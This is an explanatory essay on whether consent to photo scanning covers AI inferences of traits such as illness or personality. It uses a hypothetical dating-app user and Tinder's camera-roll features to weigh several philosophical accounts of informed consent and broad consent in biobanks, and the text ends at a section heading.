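# Informed consent and AI systems that infer personal traits from images

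## How AI infers traits from images, and why consent is in doubt

Trait inference from images is the use of AI to draw conclusions about people from photographs, for example that someone is ill, has money, goes to church or tends to worry. These inferred traits are characteristics that the person did not state. Companies that analyse photos often ask permission first, and the permission normally covers the photos. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether it also covers the conclusions, which the person who provided the photos may not have thought of.

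Mara, a hypothetical user, joins a fictional dating app that offers to scan the 4,000 photos on her phone and suggest the best ones for her profile. She taps "Allow". The scan finds some flattering pictures, but it also produces three conclusions about her. One selfie shows a box labelled levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, on the kitchen counter, so the system infers that Mara has epilepsy. Across several hundred photos, a man who used to appear every weekend stops appearing, a ring disappears from Mara's hand and the rooms in the background change, so the system infers that she has recently separated. Another program analyses her face and gives her a score for emotional stability. Mara entered none of this information herself, and she allowed the scan because she wanted a good picture.

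### Three kinds of inference

The epilepsy conclusion comes from *reading a visible detail*. Anyone who looked closely at that one picture and knew the drug could conclude the same thing, perhaps wrongly, since the box might belong to a flatmate. The separation conclusion comes from *reasoning from context*, where many clues that prove little alone add up to a likely story. Men disappear from photos because they take jobs abroad, and rooms change when people redecorate, but all of it happening in the same month suggests a break-up. The personality score comes from *statistical correlation learned from other people's data*. A developer found that certain facial features went along with certain questionnaire answers in a group of strangers, and applied the pattern to Mara. Her face does not show her emotional stability directly, as the box shows the name of the drug.

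A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, can do the first two. One part of it cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language part takes in those lists together with the words of a question and produces an answer piece by piece. The model learned to match the shapes on the box to letters by training on huge numbers of pictures paired with text, and it learned the link between levetiracetam and epilepsy by training on ordinary documents. To infer the separation, a developer can give the model many photos at once, or have it describe each photo in a line and then give it all the lines in date order. The developer does not have to build a detector for epilepsy or break-ups. A developer who asks only for "this person's lifestyle" may get either conclusion, and so may not be able to list in advance the traits that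 the system will infer.

The personality score requires a trained classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples how to sort or score new cases. The developer collects face photos x₁ to xₙ from n people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire, with scores y₁ to yₙ. The model f has adjustable parameters θ, and training finds the θ that minimizes the total squared error, Σ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)². The developer then runs Mara's photo through the trained model to get her score. Mara never filled in the questionnaire, so her score estimates how people whose faces resemble hers, in whatever respects the model picked up, would answer it. How often such estimates are right is contested.

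The three kinds classify evidence rather than software, so they do not always correspond to separate programs. A vision-language model that guesses Mara's temperament from her face also relies on correlation, whatever explanation it gives.

Some evidence suggests that only the third kind is new. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, examined 321 documented incidents in which AI products had put people's privacy at risk. They used a list of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove drew up in 2006 to judge whether AI had created each risk, made an existing one worse or changed nothing of substance. Only one category of risk was entirely missing from Solove's list. They call it phrenology or physiognomy, after the pseudosciences of reading character from the skull and face, and their example is the belief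 that AI can detect sexual orientation from physical attributes. They trace it to AI's ability to learn arbitrary classification functions, which the developer exploits in scoring Mara's face. On their scheme the medicine box would probably count as an old risk made worse, because a dinner guest could always read the label but would not read every label in 4,000 photos. The incidents come from a database that journalists compile, so the study is good evidence of which kinds of risk exist but poor evidence of how common each kind is.

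### Tinder's photo features

The app Mara thought she was getting resembles a real tool, Tinder's Photo Selector. *Tinder will use AI to help you pick your best profile picture* (Morris, 2024) reports that Tinder began testing it in August 2023 and released it more widely from July 2024. The user supplies a selfie or an existing profile photo, and the software compares the face with those in the phone's photo library, or "camera roll". It leaves out group photos and offers a shortlist. Tinder's *What's Photo Selector?* describes the tool as running on the phone and choosing by features such as lighting. This partly answers an objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that Tinder did not tell users the parameters behind the choice. A tool that picks well-lit pictures of someone does not need to infer anything about her.

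Match Group (2025), Tinder's parent company, told investors in its remarks on the first quarter of 2025 that it was testing a new matching system in New Zealand. With users' permission, the system used "insights gleaned from their phone's camera roll" and answers to questions to propose a personalised match each day. By November 2025 the feature, called Chemistry, was also available in Australia, according to PetaPixel's *Tinder Wants to See Your Photos to Find Better Matches*, which gives the example of a user with hiking pictures meeting other hikers. At the time, Meta was experimenting with scanning private photos to find ones worth sharing.

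On 12 March 2026, Tinder announced what it calls Camera Roll Scan. According to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026), the scan looks for patterns across a user's photos and turns them into "Photo Insights" about interests, lifestyle and personality. Users would have to opt in. The scan had not yet launched under that name, and Tinder planned to test it later in the year in Australia, Canada and the United States. Android Authority's *Tinder wants you to give its AI access* (2026) quotes Mark Kantor, Tinder's head of product, as saying that a user with one picture of a dog among 20,000 is "not really a dog person". Like the inference that revealed Mara's separation, this one draws on context, since it depends more on the count across the whole library than on any single picture.

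Kantor also said of the data that the feature draws from photos, "It's purely on your device." According to Tinder's help page, *Photo Insights*, the phone does the initial scan of the camera roll and the face matching that finds pictures of the user, and Tinder receives no biometric data, meaning measurements of the face. But the page also says that Tinder temporarily uploads some of the photos to its servers and shares them with its AI technology provider to help identify "themes and patterns". Tinder promptly deletes the uploaded photos unless the user adds them to the profile. Kantor's remark is therefore accurate for the face matching but not for the step most relevant here, in which an AI system infers the user's traits from the photos.

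The user's main choice is whether to allow the scan at all. Android Authority reports that users cannot pick which photos the scan covers, although it skips deleted photos and the phone's hidden folder. According to 404 Media's *Tinder Plans to Let AI Scan Your Camera Roll*, the scan therefore takes in family pictures and sensitive documents along with gym selfies. It would also include a kitchen selfie with a medicine box. Users can still change the app's access to the camera roll in the phone's settings, and nothing goes onto their profile unless they put it there.

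Users can control what appears on their profiles without controlling what the AI infers about them. An older version of Tinder's help page described a review step in which users saw their Photo Insights, chose which to keep before Tinder used them, and could later delete the ones they had kept. Tinder deleted rejected insights within 90 days and might analyse them in the meantime to improve the feature. When Chemistry reached the United States and Canada, *Tinder's Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches* (Ticong, 2026) likewise reported that users could look up the insights behind their daily matches in the app and remove any they disliked. The newer help page describes no such review. On that page, Tinder says users choose what appears on their profiles, and that it will use the insights to personalise the app and "better connect you with others".

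Tinder warns users that its suggestions may touch on cultural, religious, political, lifestyle "or other potentially sensitive topics", and that the technology may get a lifestyle theme wrong. The list doesn't name health, though its last phrase could include it. Tinder describes face matching only as a way to find pictures of the user, not as a source of personality scores. Mara's app goes further than Tinder's description in both respects. Otherwise the two work in much the same way. The user agrees once to a scan of their whole photo library, for help with a profile, and the app draws conclusions about them.

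### What consent means

Consent is the act of permitting someone to do something that would otherwise wrong you. For example, a homeowner's consent makes a person who enters the house a guest rather than a trespasser.

Valid consent is consent that makes the act permissible. People can say yes without giving valid consent, for example when someone has lied to them about what they are agreeing to or has threatened them.

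Consent is informed when a person who is able to decide agrees voluntarily, after being told enough about the decision and adequately understanding it. Doctors and researchers follow this standard when they ask a patient to accept an operation or join a trial.

Under the regulatory model called notice and consent, an organisation describes its practices, and a person permits them by agreeing or failing to object. This can require far less than informed consent does. EFF gives the example of Bumble, another dating app, which introduced opening messages written by AI in December 2023. Users saw a pop-up each time they opened the app until they tapped "Okay". EFF argues that Bumble never asked for consent, and the European privacy group noyb has complained to the Austrian regulator about a "fake" consent banner. These are campaigners' accusations, and legal systems have their own tests for what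 counts as agreement. Still, tapping a button to dismiss a pop-up is weak evidence of understanding.

Mara's case is better than that, because she wanted the scan and nobody wore her down. Her consent was probably valid for looking through her photos to find good ones. It is less clear that she gave *meaningful consent*, which is consent that is valid for what was actually done, including the inference and the sharing.

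### The argument from unforeseeability

An unforeseeable inference is one that the person could not reasonably have expected when she shared the image. The argument from unforeseeability runs as follows:

1. Consent authorises an act only if the person understands what the act is.
2. People who share images cannot foresee which traits will be inferred.
3. Inferring a trait is a further act that needs its own authorisation.

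So agreeing to share images does not authorise the inference.

The third premise, that drawing a conclusion from a photo is a separate act from looking at it, matters more than it first appears to. If the inference were part of looking, Mara's permission to look would cover it, much as a host who invites people in can hardly complain that they notice the furniture. If it is a separate act, her tap must have covered it as well. By the other two premises, it did not, because she could not foresee the inference and so did not understand it well enough to authorise it.

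The argument has a gap between its first premise, which is about whether the person understands the act, and its second, which concerns the particular traits a system will infer. Mara might know that the app will draw conclusions about her without knowing that epilepsy will be one of them. She understands the act if it is described as "drawing conclusions about Mara", but not if it is described as "finding out that Mara has epilepsy". Anyone who defends the argument needs a reason to prefer the second description.

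The conclusion is also limited to the agreement to share. Mara could perhaps authorise an inference by consenting to it separately. The review step in Tinder's older process offers something close to this, but users saw each insight only after the system had produced it, so they could authorise keeping and using the insight but not the inference itself.

All three premises are disputed. One objection to the first is that patients validly consent to operations while knowing very little about what the surgeon will do once they are asleep. Valid consent therefore cannot require complete understanding, and anyone who holds the premise has to say how much understanding is enough.

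The second premise is partly a question of fact, and it looks stronger for some inferences than for others. Mara could have spotted the medicine box if she had checked her photos for such clues. Tinder's users can read beforehand that religion and politics may come up. But Mara could not have learned her emotional stability score by looking in the mirror, because the pattern behind it lies in other people's answers.

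The objection to the third premise is that people draw conclusions about one another all the time without asking. If a friend notices the box in Mara's selfie and thinks of epilepsy, most people would say the friend hasn't wronged her. A defender of the premise then has to explain how the app is different. It goes through every photo she has, and it may keep the result and use it to decide whom she meets. Those are real differences, but it isn't obvious that they make the inference itself wrong, rather than the search before it or the use after it.

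## What a person must understand to give valid consent

People who join clinical trials often misunderstand them, even after a doctor has explained them. In *Informed Consent*, the philosophers Millum and Bromwich (2021) cite a survey of American cancer patients in trials. It found that 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested was already proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Nearly two-thirds did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires people to understand the main facts about what they agree to, researchers have experimented on many people without it. Yet the trials continued much as before, and few ethicists called for a halt.

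The same uncertainty applies to Mara's case. The first premise of the argument from unforeseeability is that consent authorises an act only if the person understands what the act is. If valid consent requires a lot of understanding, Mara's tap on "Allow" authorised very little, but if a rough idea is enough, it may have authorised inferring epilepsy as well as choosing flattering photos.

### Four accounts

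The most demanding account comes from Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), a standard work in medical ethics. It distinguishes two senses of informed consent. In the first, called autonomous authorisation, a person knowingly and freely permits something. In the second, a person satisfies an institution's rules, for example by signing the right form, and may not have authorised anything in a meaningful sense. Mara's tap satisfied the app's rules, but to be an autonomous authorisation it would also have to rest on substantial understanding. Millum and Bromwich take this to mean that the person understands everything true about the act that would sway her decision, and many people would hesitate if they knew that a scan would label them epileptic. The understanding can come from any source, so if Mara designed such systems for a living, she could authorise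 the scan without anyone explaining it to her.

*Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) treats consent as the waiving of a right. People waive rights by communicating, so the waiver works only if the communication succeeds. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) describes the result as a meeting of minds, in which one party discloses the nature, purpose, risks and benefits of the act and the alternatives to it, and the other understands them. On this account, Mara and the company had no meeting of minds about health, because nobody mentioned it to her. But Manson and O'Neill also deny that consent can be fully specific, or that more specific consent is always better, so they would not expect the company to list every trait.

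Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that a person must understand just three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. She does not have to understand the risks or purposes. Their main reason is that valid consent has to be possible. People can consent to join a trial of an experimental vaccine even though nobody knows all its risks, and someone who has never had sex can agree to it without knowing what it will be like. But some understanding is required, so a patient who mishears a request for blood as a question about the traffic does not consent by saying yes. Mara knew that she was giving permission and that she could have declined, but it is harder to say whether she knew what she was permitting.

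Dougherty thinks that a lack of information can invalidate consent in three ways. The other party may have gotten the person's consent by failing to tell her something it owed her. She may not have even a rough idea of the act. Or she may know what the act is but not its major risks or the alternatives, even though nobody is at fault. Mara's consent could fail on any of these grounds, so anyone defending it has to address all three.

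### Which description the consent has to fit

Any act can be accurately described in countless ways. Millum and Bromwich give the example of taking blood, which a doctor could describe as doing something to someone's body, or as moving a steel cylinder through the skin at a certain speed. A patient who understood only the first description would not know what he was agreeing to, and no patient needs the second. Similarly, when the system reads the box of levetiracetam, "analyse my photos" and "work out whether I am ill" both describe the same run of the program. Mara agreed to have her photos analysed, and never thought of this as working out whether she was ill.

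Their solution starts from the purpose of consent, which is to change what one person may do to another. The person consenting therefore has to understand the description that captures this change. A patient who lets a doctor "draw" his blood permits her to put a hypodermic needle into his arm and take some out. She may not use a different sort of needle or put it somewhere else. If he thinks she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch his blood, he has permitted nothing, because he doesn't understand that she will insert a needle and remove blood, which would violate his rights without his consent.

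The Big Needle case is harder. Dr Al-Bishi asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm to take a muscle sample. The procedure uses a gun needle, much wider than the needle for an ordinary blood test. The consent form describes it accurately and she has offered to show him the equipment, but Vincent is squeamish and doesn't look. He pictures a syringe and says yes. He would have refused if he had known the size of the needle.

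Millum and Bromwich reject two quick ways of deciding whether Vincent understood her. People can understand each other without picturing the same thing. If Freya texts Massimo that she is outside in her car, and he expects a red Corvette but finds a white Mini, her message has still got through. Nor is it enough that the word fits, because a gramophone needle is also a needle and Vincent has not agreed to one of those. What counts is what each of them took the word to cover in that setting. Here they draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained how speakers convey more than their literal words because listeners assume that they are being cooperative and relevant. In a clinic, "needle" conveys "medical needle". That leaves several possible outcomes:

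- If Vincent took the doctor to mean any medical needle, he consented to the gun needle, although he had never heard of one and would have refused if he had seen it.
- If he took her to mean a syringe and she meant any medical needle, he consented to a syringe and nothing larger.
- If he took her to mean a syringe and she meant the gun needle in particular, the communication failed and he consented to nothing.

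Suppose Mara's app asked to "analyse your photos to help your profile", and she took this to mean choosing flattering pictures. If the company meant anything that might improve her dating life, she consented only to the choosing of pictures. If it meant extracting personal traits in particular, she consented to nothing, not even the choosing of pictures. But if Mara instead thought the app would learn whatever it could about her, her consent covers the epilepsy inference, even though she would have refused had anyone asked her about it directly.

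This makes it hard to give a single verdict on an app. For Millum and Bromwich, valid consent depends on what each person actually understood, not what she ought to have understood, and millions of people may tap the same button with different ideas of what "analyse" means. The same wording could therefore get valid consent from Mara's neighbour and invalid consent from Mara.

They soften the result by separating whether consent is valid from whether someone is to blame for relying on it. Dr Al-Bishi probably did nothing wrong, since she had no reason to suspect Vincent's mistake. A company whose own user research showed that most people read the button as "pick nice photos" would have reason to suspect a mistake. Validity also matters when nobody is to blame. In a case they take from Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, a woman mishears a request for her lawn blower as a request for her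 lawn mower and agrees. The borrower is innocent, but if he had asked to keep the blower, she would have grounds to ask for it back. An inferred trait is more like the lawn blower than the needle, because the company can delete it once the misunderstanding is discovered.

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher O'Neill (2001) takes the point about descriptions much further. Consent, like belief, is an attitude towards a statement, and holding it towards one true description of a thing does not automatically mean holding it towards another. A tenant can believe that the man at the door is the plumber without believing that he is her landlord's brother, even if he is both. O'Neill argues that consent to a proposal likewise does not transfer to its logical implications, its causal consequences or its more specific aspects. Someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding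 what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving bad news. Working out that Mara has epilepsy is a more specific aspect of analysing her photos, or perhaps a consequence of it, and in either case her consent did not cover it.

The first premise has no better support than O'Neill's reasoning, but that reasoning also undermines much ordinary consent. A patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to it under the description "letting the nurse with cold hands hold my wrist", but it would be odd to call the test unauthorised for that reason. O'Neill partly accepts this result, concluding that "rather little can be legitimated by appeal to consent". Anyone who wants consent to keep its everyday role has to say which of the more specific descriptions matter.

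Dougherty quotes a promising test from the philosopher Tom Walker. The patient must understand every aspect of the act that it would be wrong to carry out without specific consent. A surgeon doesn't need separate permission to touch a patient with cold hands, but does need permission to remove an organ, and the patient's agreement to "an operation" is not enough.

The dispute about Mara is now about whether it would be wrong to infer that she is ill without her specific consent to that inference. If it would, agreeing to "analysis" does not cover it. If it wouldn't, the inference is a detail of something she has already allowed. The first premise of the argument cannot settle this, so it depends on the third, the claim that an inference needs its own authorisation. The problem is less visible in medicine because people broadly agree about the boundaries of the body, but they agree much less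 about conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts an intimate examination without consent, which is a serious violation, with a doctor looking carefully at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk to detect cancer, which may not violate informed consent at all. Like Mara's app, that doctor infers from someone's appearance whether she is ill. Anyone who thinks the app needed specific permission has to explain why the doctor did not, and they cannot get that explanation from a theory of consent.

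### Whose ignorance counts

The person who asks for consent usually also chooses how to describe what the other person is agreeing to. In 1963 researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly a weakened body would reject them. The physician who dealt with most of the patients told them the injection was a skin test for immunity or resistance, and that a lump would form and then disappear. Each of these statements was defensible, but no one told the patients that the cells were cancerous or that the procedure was an experiment. The researchers thought it did not matter that the cells were cancerous, since the body would reject any foreign cells, and they did not want to cause what they saw as needless fear.

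Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, treat knowingly withholding a fact that matters to another person's decision as a kind of fraud, because whoever withholds it takes over part of the decision. On their view, the consent fails because the researchers controlled the choice, regardless of what the patients understood.

They support this with a comparison. A drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. One researcher knows of A and B, discloses both, and adds that there may be unknown risks. Another knows of A, B and C but discloses only A and B, with the same warning. Volunteers in both trials understand the same facts, yet their consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second, so the difference cannot lie in what they understood. Similarly, suppose two companies show Mara identical screens. At one, nobody knows that the system draws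 medical conclusions, because the developer asked it only about "lifestyle". At the other, engineers have seen "probable epilepsy" in the test results and left it out of the description. Mara understands the same facts in both cases, but only the second company has deceived her.

Millum and Bromwich conclude from this that the person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the other person's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. The engineers who saw the epilepsy label know the fact and can guess that it matters. The third condition gives the company more room. Patients expect doctors to mention serious risks, but people who have used a lot of apps may expect to hear very little. It would be perverse if an industry could reduce its duties by habitually saying nothing, so the rule depends heavily on what counts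 as a reasonable expectation.

The rule separates what the company must disclose from what Mara must understand, and Millum and Bromwich's case Misconceived Consent shows why they keep the two apart. Miguel has advanced lung cancer, and his oncologist has carefully explained the risks of an experimental vaccine. A week after he agrees to take part, when he has had the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. "I'm sure this is safe," he says, "you're a doctor, after all!" Faden and Beauchamp's account makes his consent invalid because he lacks a belief that bears on his decision. Millum and Bromwich consider it valid because Miguel knew that he was letting a doctor inject him with an experimental vaccine, and she hid nothing from him. She may have a duty to correct him, but that is a duty to help him decide well, not a condition of valid consent. Suppose Mara's app had warned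 her that its suggestions might touch on sensitive topics, as Tinder warns its users, and had also mentioned health. If she read the warning but thought that no dating app would really do such a thing, she would be in Miguel's position, and her consent would be valid.

To explain why the warning makes so much difference, Dougherty starts with a non-medical example adapted from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. In Hazardous Waste, officials dig up dangerous waste to move it, and a pedestrian takes a short cut through the site and gets hurt. Whether the officials can answer "you chose to walk there" depends on whether they had a good reason to dig and whether they put up signs. Dougherty calls their obligations facilitative duties, which are duties to put someone in a good enough position to choose. A party that breaches such a duty, and gets the choice it wanted as a result, cannot use that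 choice to justify itself. If the officials had put up a full warning and the pedestrian had read only the first word, the fault would lie with the pedestrian. A company that says "she tapped Allow" is likewise relying on Mara's choice, and can do so only if it warned her first.

A sign that nobody will read is a weak defence for someone who claims to have obtained consent. Dougherty accepts that people who skip terms and conditions of reasonable length take responsibility for not knowing what is in them. But Millum and Bromwich point out that long forms in dense language, which people associate with terms and conditions, suggest that nobody expects them to be read. They add that someone who keeps explaining things in a way known to fail, when better ways exist, risks taking control of the decision as surely as someone who withholds the facts.

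In Dougherty's next case, Uninformed, a physician does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient does not want to be sterile, but he signs the form and has the operation. His signature is not valid consent, because the physician got it by breaching a duty. The breach invalidates consent only if it explains why the patient agreed. If he would have signed anyway, the physician was negligent but operated with consent. Mara's consent likewise depends on what she would have done if told. If she keeps her epilepsy private and would have declined, the second company's silence invalidates her consent. If she mentions it on first dates and would have tapped "Allow" anyway, her consent is valid, although the company treated her badly.

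Concealing a fact does not always invalidate consent, even if the person would have cared about it. Dougherty imagines a political candidate who accepts a donation from an unsavoury foundation and illegally conceals it. A neighbour who would never knowingly host someone who had done this invites the candidate to dinner. The candidate is not trespassing, because the duty to publish donations exists for the sake of voters, not dinner hosts. By the same logic, if a company had to publish the name of its AI supplier purely so that the public could scrutinise the industry, failing to do so would not invalidate Mara's consent. A duty to tell users that the scan draws conclusions about illness would be different, because its purpose is to help them decide whether to consent.

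The four accounts treat the two companies as follows, on the assumption that Mara would have refused if she had known.

| Account | Nobody knew that the system would infer illness | The company knew and did not tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Invalid on a strict reading, because she lacked a fact that would have changed her mind | Invalid, unless she already knew from another source |
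| Manson and O'Neill | Probably valid, since the company had nothing more to communicate | Invalid, because no communication took place about the fact that mattered |
| Millum and Bromwich | Valid if the inference falls within what both sides took "analyse" to cover | Invalid, because the company controlled her decision |
| Dougherty | Probably valid, since the company breached no duty to tell her | Invalid, because the breach explains why she agreed |

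One drawback of the strict reading of Faden and Beauchamp is that nobody could validly consent to an experimental drug with an undiscovered side effect. Their supporters could narrow the requirement to facts that the other party knows. Millum and Bromwich reply that this gives the right answer for no good reason, because a person's ability to decide by her own values does not depend on what a researcher happens to have found out. Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that the control Millum and Bromwich worry about is itself control over an autonomous choice. *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* makes a similar point against another rival theory: several functions people assign to consent, such as control and the protection of a person's values, are arguably ways of protecting autonomy.

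The most common situation with a vision-language model probably lies between the two columns. The developer does not know that the system infers epilepsy, but could have found out by running it on a few hundred kitchen selfies. Millum and Bromwich disagree with Dougherty about such cases. They conclude that a researcher who has not noticed published reports of a serious risk has failed in her professional duty to keep up, but that the consent remains valid because she cannot control a decision by withholding information she doesn't have. Dougherty's duty to disclose extends to whatever the party seeking consent can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to mention radiation, because no one understood the danger, but a researcher in 2000 who knew of it would have one.

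Dougherty's version seems better suited to software. On Millum and Bromwich's view, a company could protect the validity of its users' consent by taking care not to discover what its system infers. They would blame the company for this, but a dating company lacks the settled professional standards that a clinical researcher has, so the blame would have little basis. Truly shared ignorance does occur, as when software found information in photographs of the retina that eye specialists had not known was there, but a legible label on a kitchen counter is not an example of it.

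### Agreeing to a surprise

All four accounts require at least a rough grasp of the act, but Dougherty raises a puzzle about this requirement. Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something as a surprise, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have given real consent with almost no idea of what Taylor will do. The natural reply is that Cameron does have a rough idea, because the surprise should be the sort of thing friends do to surprise each other. If it turns out to be a punch, Cameron can fairly complain that the agreement didn't cover that sort of thing.

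Dougherty then changes the example so that Cameron did not know the surprise was possible. Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm in a way that makes the fingers curl by themselves. Cameron may seem to have consented to this too, which would mean that people can consent to acts they could not have imagined. A defender of the requirement can answer that Cameron did not consent to this act, but that it was permissible because Cameron wanted a new experience. Dougherty leans towards the defender but finds the arguments closely balanced.

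Suppose Mara's app had invited her to discover what her photos reveal about her, which is close to asking whether it may surprise her. She would probably have expected to learn about her hobbies, her favourite places, or how often she smiles. Epilepsy seems like the punch, because although it is a revelation, she can fairly say it is not the kind she agreed to. Her score for emotional stability is more like the stroked tendon, because she may not have known that anyone tries to calculate such a thing from a face. The defender's fallback doesn't help the company here, because Mara wanted a good picture, whereas Cameron wanted a novelty.

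Another of Dougherty's cases is a problem for the argument from unforeseeability itself. A nurse explains that the doctor will pass a tube into a patient's stomach to remove some cells. The patient is sure the nurse is mistaken and the tube will carry a camera, like last time, but says either would be fine. The doctor removes the cells, as the nurse said, and the consent is valid. The patient did not expect a biopsy, but it was enough that they could conceive of one and included it in the permission.

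A person can consent to something she does not expect to happen. The argument from unforeseeability therefore uses the wrong test when it defines an unforeseeable inference as one the person could not reasonably have expected. If Mara had thought "it might find anything, even the epilepsy, though I doubt it", her permission would have covered the inference. The argument needs a different premise, either that people cannot conceive of the inference or that they did not include it in what they allowed. The first is hard to defend for a readable medicine box but easier for personality scores from faces, at least until such scores become well known. The second may be true of Mara in both cases, but it depends on what she had in mind when she tapped, and a clearer request could change that.

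A company can make its request clearer even if it does not know what its system will find, because people can accept risks that they cannot describe in detail. Dougherty gives the example of a patient who cannot follow an explanation of an operation's side effects. The patient can still learn that minor ones are likely, and can take responsibility for not knowing what they are. Similarly, without reading a list of traits, Mara could learn that the scan may lead to conclusions about intimate matters, that some will be wrong, and who will see them.

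Dougherty does not think that people can take on every risk in this way. Suppose a refugee is trapped under a collapsed shelter, and a medic who shares no language with him uses gestures to offer to pull him out. The refugee gives a thumbs-up. He doesn't know that moving him carries a 50% risk of paralysis, or that engineers are on their way who could free him safely, although there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse further and kill him first. The medic has explained as much as anyone could, but the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know the major risks or the alternatives. The medic may have to act anyway, guided by the refugee's best interests. A company that cannot explain the major risks of its scan also lacks valid consent, and it has no emergency to justify going ahead. If it leaves Mara's photos alone, the worst that happens is a less flattering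 profile.

### Broad consent in biobanks

Medical research already relies on consent to unknown uses. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has yet designed, so donors cannot understand those studies in advance. Asking every donor again for each study is expensive, although some biobanks do return to donors as new uses arise, which is called dynamic consent. One alternative is blanket consent, a single permission for any future use. Another is broad consent, which *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (2024) describes as a single permission for unspecified future uses within restrictions on governance, risk and oversight. In 2018 the United States revised the Common Rule, its regulation for federally supported research, to allow broad consent for later research on identifiable samples and information. *Understanding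 Broad Consent* (2020) stresses that broad consent replaces consent to each study and is not a waiver of consent.

Critics say that people who give open-ended consent know too little for it to count as informed. *Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (2025) reports the objections that convenience does not justify lowering the standard and that people's values may change after they donate. Without details of the research, donors may also be unable to act on the values they have now. For example, someone might gladly give blood for cancer research but refuse to help with a study of the genetics of intelligence.

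Defenders of broad consent have a good answer on risk. *Broad consent for biobanks is best – provided it is also deep* (2019) argues that the main danger to donors is informational and comes from storing sensitive information about them for long periods. The chance of harm depends mostly on the biobank's competence and policies, which it can describe when someone donates. A donor can therefore understand the main risk without knowing anything about the studies. This fits Dougherty's requirement that people grasp the major risks, and it fits Millum and Bromwich's account if donor and biobank both take "future health research" to cover a wide range of studies. O'Neill's point about descriptions is harder to meet, since permission for "health research" would not automatically extend to any particular study.

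The answer works only to the extent that the main risk is a leak. A donor who objects to research on intelligence will still object if the biobank keeps the samples secure. The answer fits Mara's case even less well, because the company can harm her by classifying her as epileptic and choosing her matches on that basis, even if its data security is perfect.

Another defence gives up the idea that the donor controls each use. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* (2017) describes broad consent as consent to governance. The donor considers an outline of the research aims and agrees to let a committee, which should include participants, oversee research within those aims. The donor then has to understand who is in charge and what limits they work under, which is much easier than understanding many future studies.

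Donors who agree to a broad category of research are also agreeing to its safeguards. An ethics committee usually reviews each new use to check that it stays within what the donors agreed to and meets the other rules of research ethics. The consent covers genuine research and excludes, for example, selling donors' names to insurers. Research participants can normally withdraw, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is because they would otherwise be under the researchers' arbitrary control. These safeguards make such broad consent tolerable. A donor who agreed to "health research" does not need to foresee every later study, because a committee that can reject unsuitable projects will review each one first.

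### Commercial image analysis

Tinder's photo scan, the closest real example to Mara's app, has parts of this arrangement. Users opt in and can later cut off access, although withdrawal is less complete if the company keeps the insights it has already drawn. Tinder also states a purpose, personalising the app, but it is so broad that it hardly limits which traits the company can infer. Consent limited to health research rules out insurance pricing, whereas almost anything about a person, including an illness, might affect whom she would like to date.

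The ethics committee is the hardest part to match. The American rules that provide for committee review govern federally supported research, so a company that funds its own product development can generally change what it infers without outside review. The change may not look like a new use. For example, the developers of Mara's app might replace its model with one that can read small print, and the app might then start inferring illnesses from medicine boxes. The button, the stated purpose and the code around the model would stay the same. In a biobank, the equivalent step would be a new study, which would need permission.

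Biobank scientists also mostly want to learn about groups. They may find that a gene raises the risk of a disease, but they do nothing to the donor whose blood helped them find it. Mara's app draws conclusions about Mara herself and acts on them. The company profits from drawing more, and it decides for itself whether they fall within her permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, demanding forms of consent become more necessary when the party asking is "conflicted and unsupervised", and when the matter is high-impact or private. By that standard, a dating app has a weaker claim to rely on broad consent than a biobank, the kind of institution for which broad consent arose.

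A company could narrow the difference by naming a limited category, such as hobbies and travel, building the system to discard everything else, and appointing outsiders to review each change of model. O'Neill, writing about genetic databases, proposed two stages of consent, in which the public consents to the system as a whole and individuals then give a more limited consent within it. Iceland tried this for a national genetic database, and critics faulted the way the public stage went. O'Neill also asked, more modestly, that individuals have simple and realistic ways to check that what happens is what they agreed to and nothing more. Mara can check which photos the app has put on her profile. But unless the company shows her its conclusions, she cannot check whether it has recorded her as epileptic, so she would not know if it had gone beyond what she allowed.

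## What image systems infer and how much of it people expect

The argument from unforeseeability relies on the claim that people who share images cannot foresee which traits a system will infer. Most of the research that seems to support this claim measures what models can infer from pictures and how often they are right. Only a few studies, most of them small, have asked people what they expected. A model's accuracy does not show whether people expect its inferences. Someone who posts a birthday cake with a 40 on it expects others to work out her age, however accurate the model is. A system can also reach a false conclusion that nobody foresaw, for instance that Mara has epilepsy when the medicine in her photo belongs to her flatmate.

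People can consent to things they do not expect, as in Dougherty's stomach-tube case. The most direct evidence about Mara's consent is therefore whether people can think of an inference before they agree to anything, while their surprise afterwards is only a rough guide.

### What models infer from photographs

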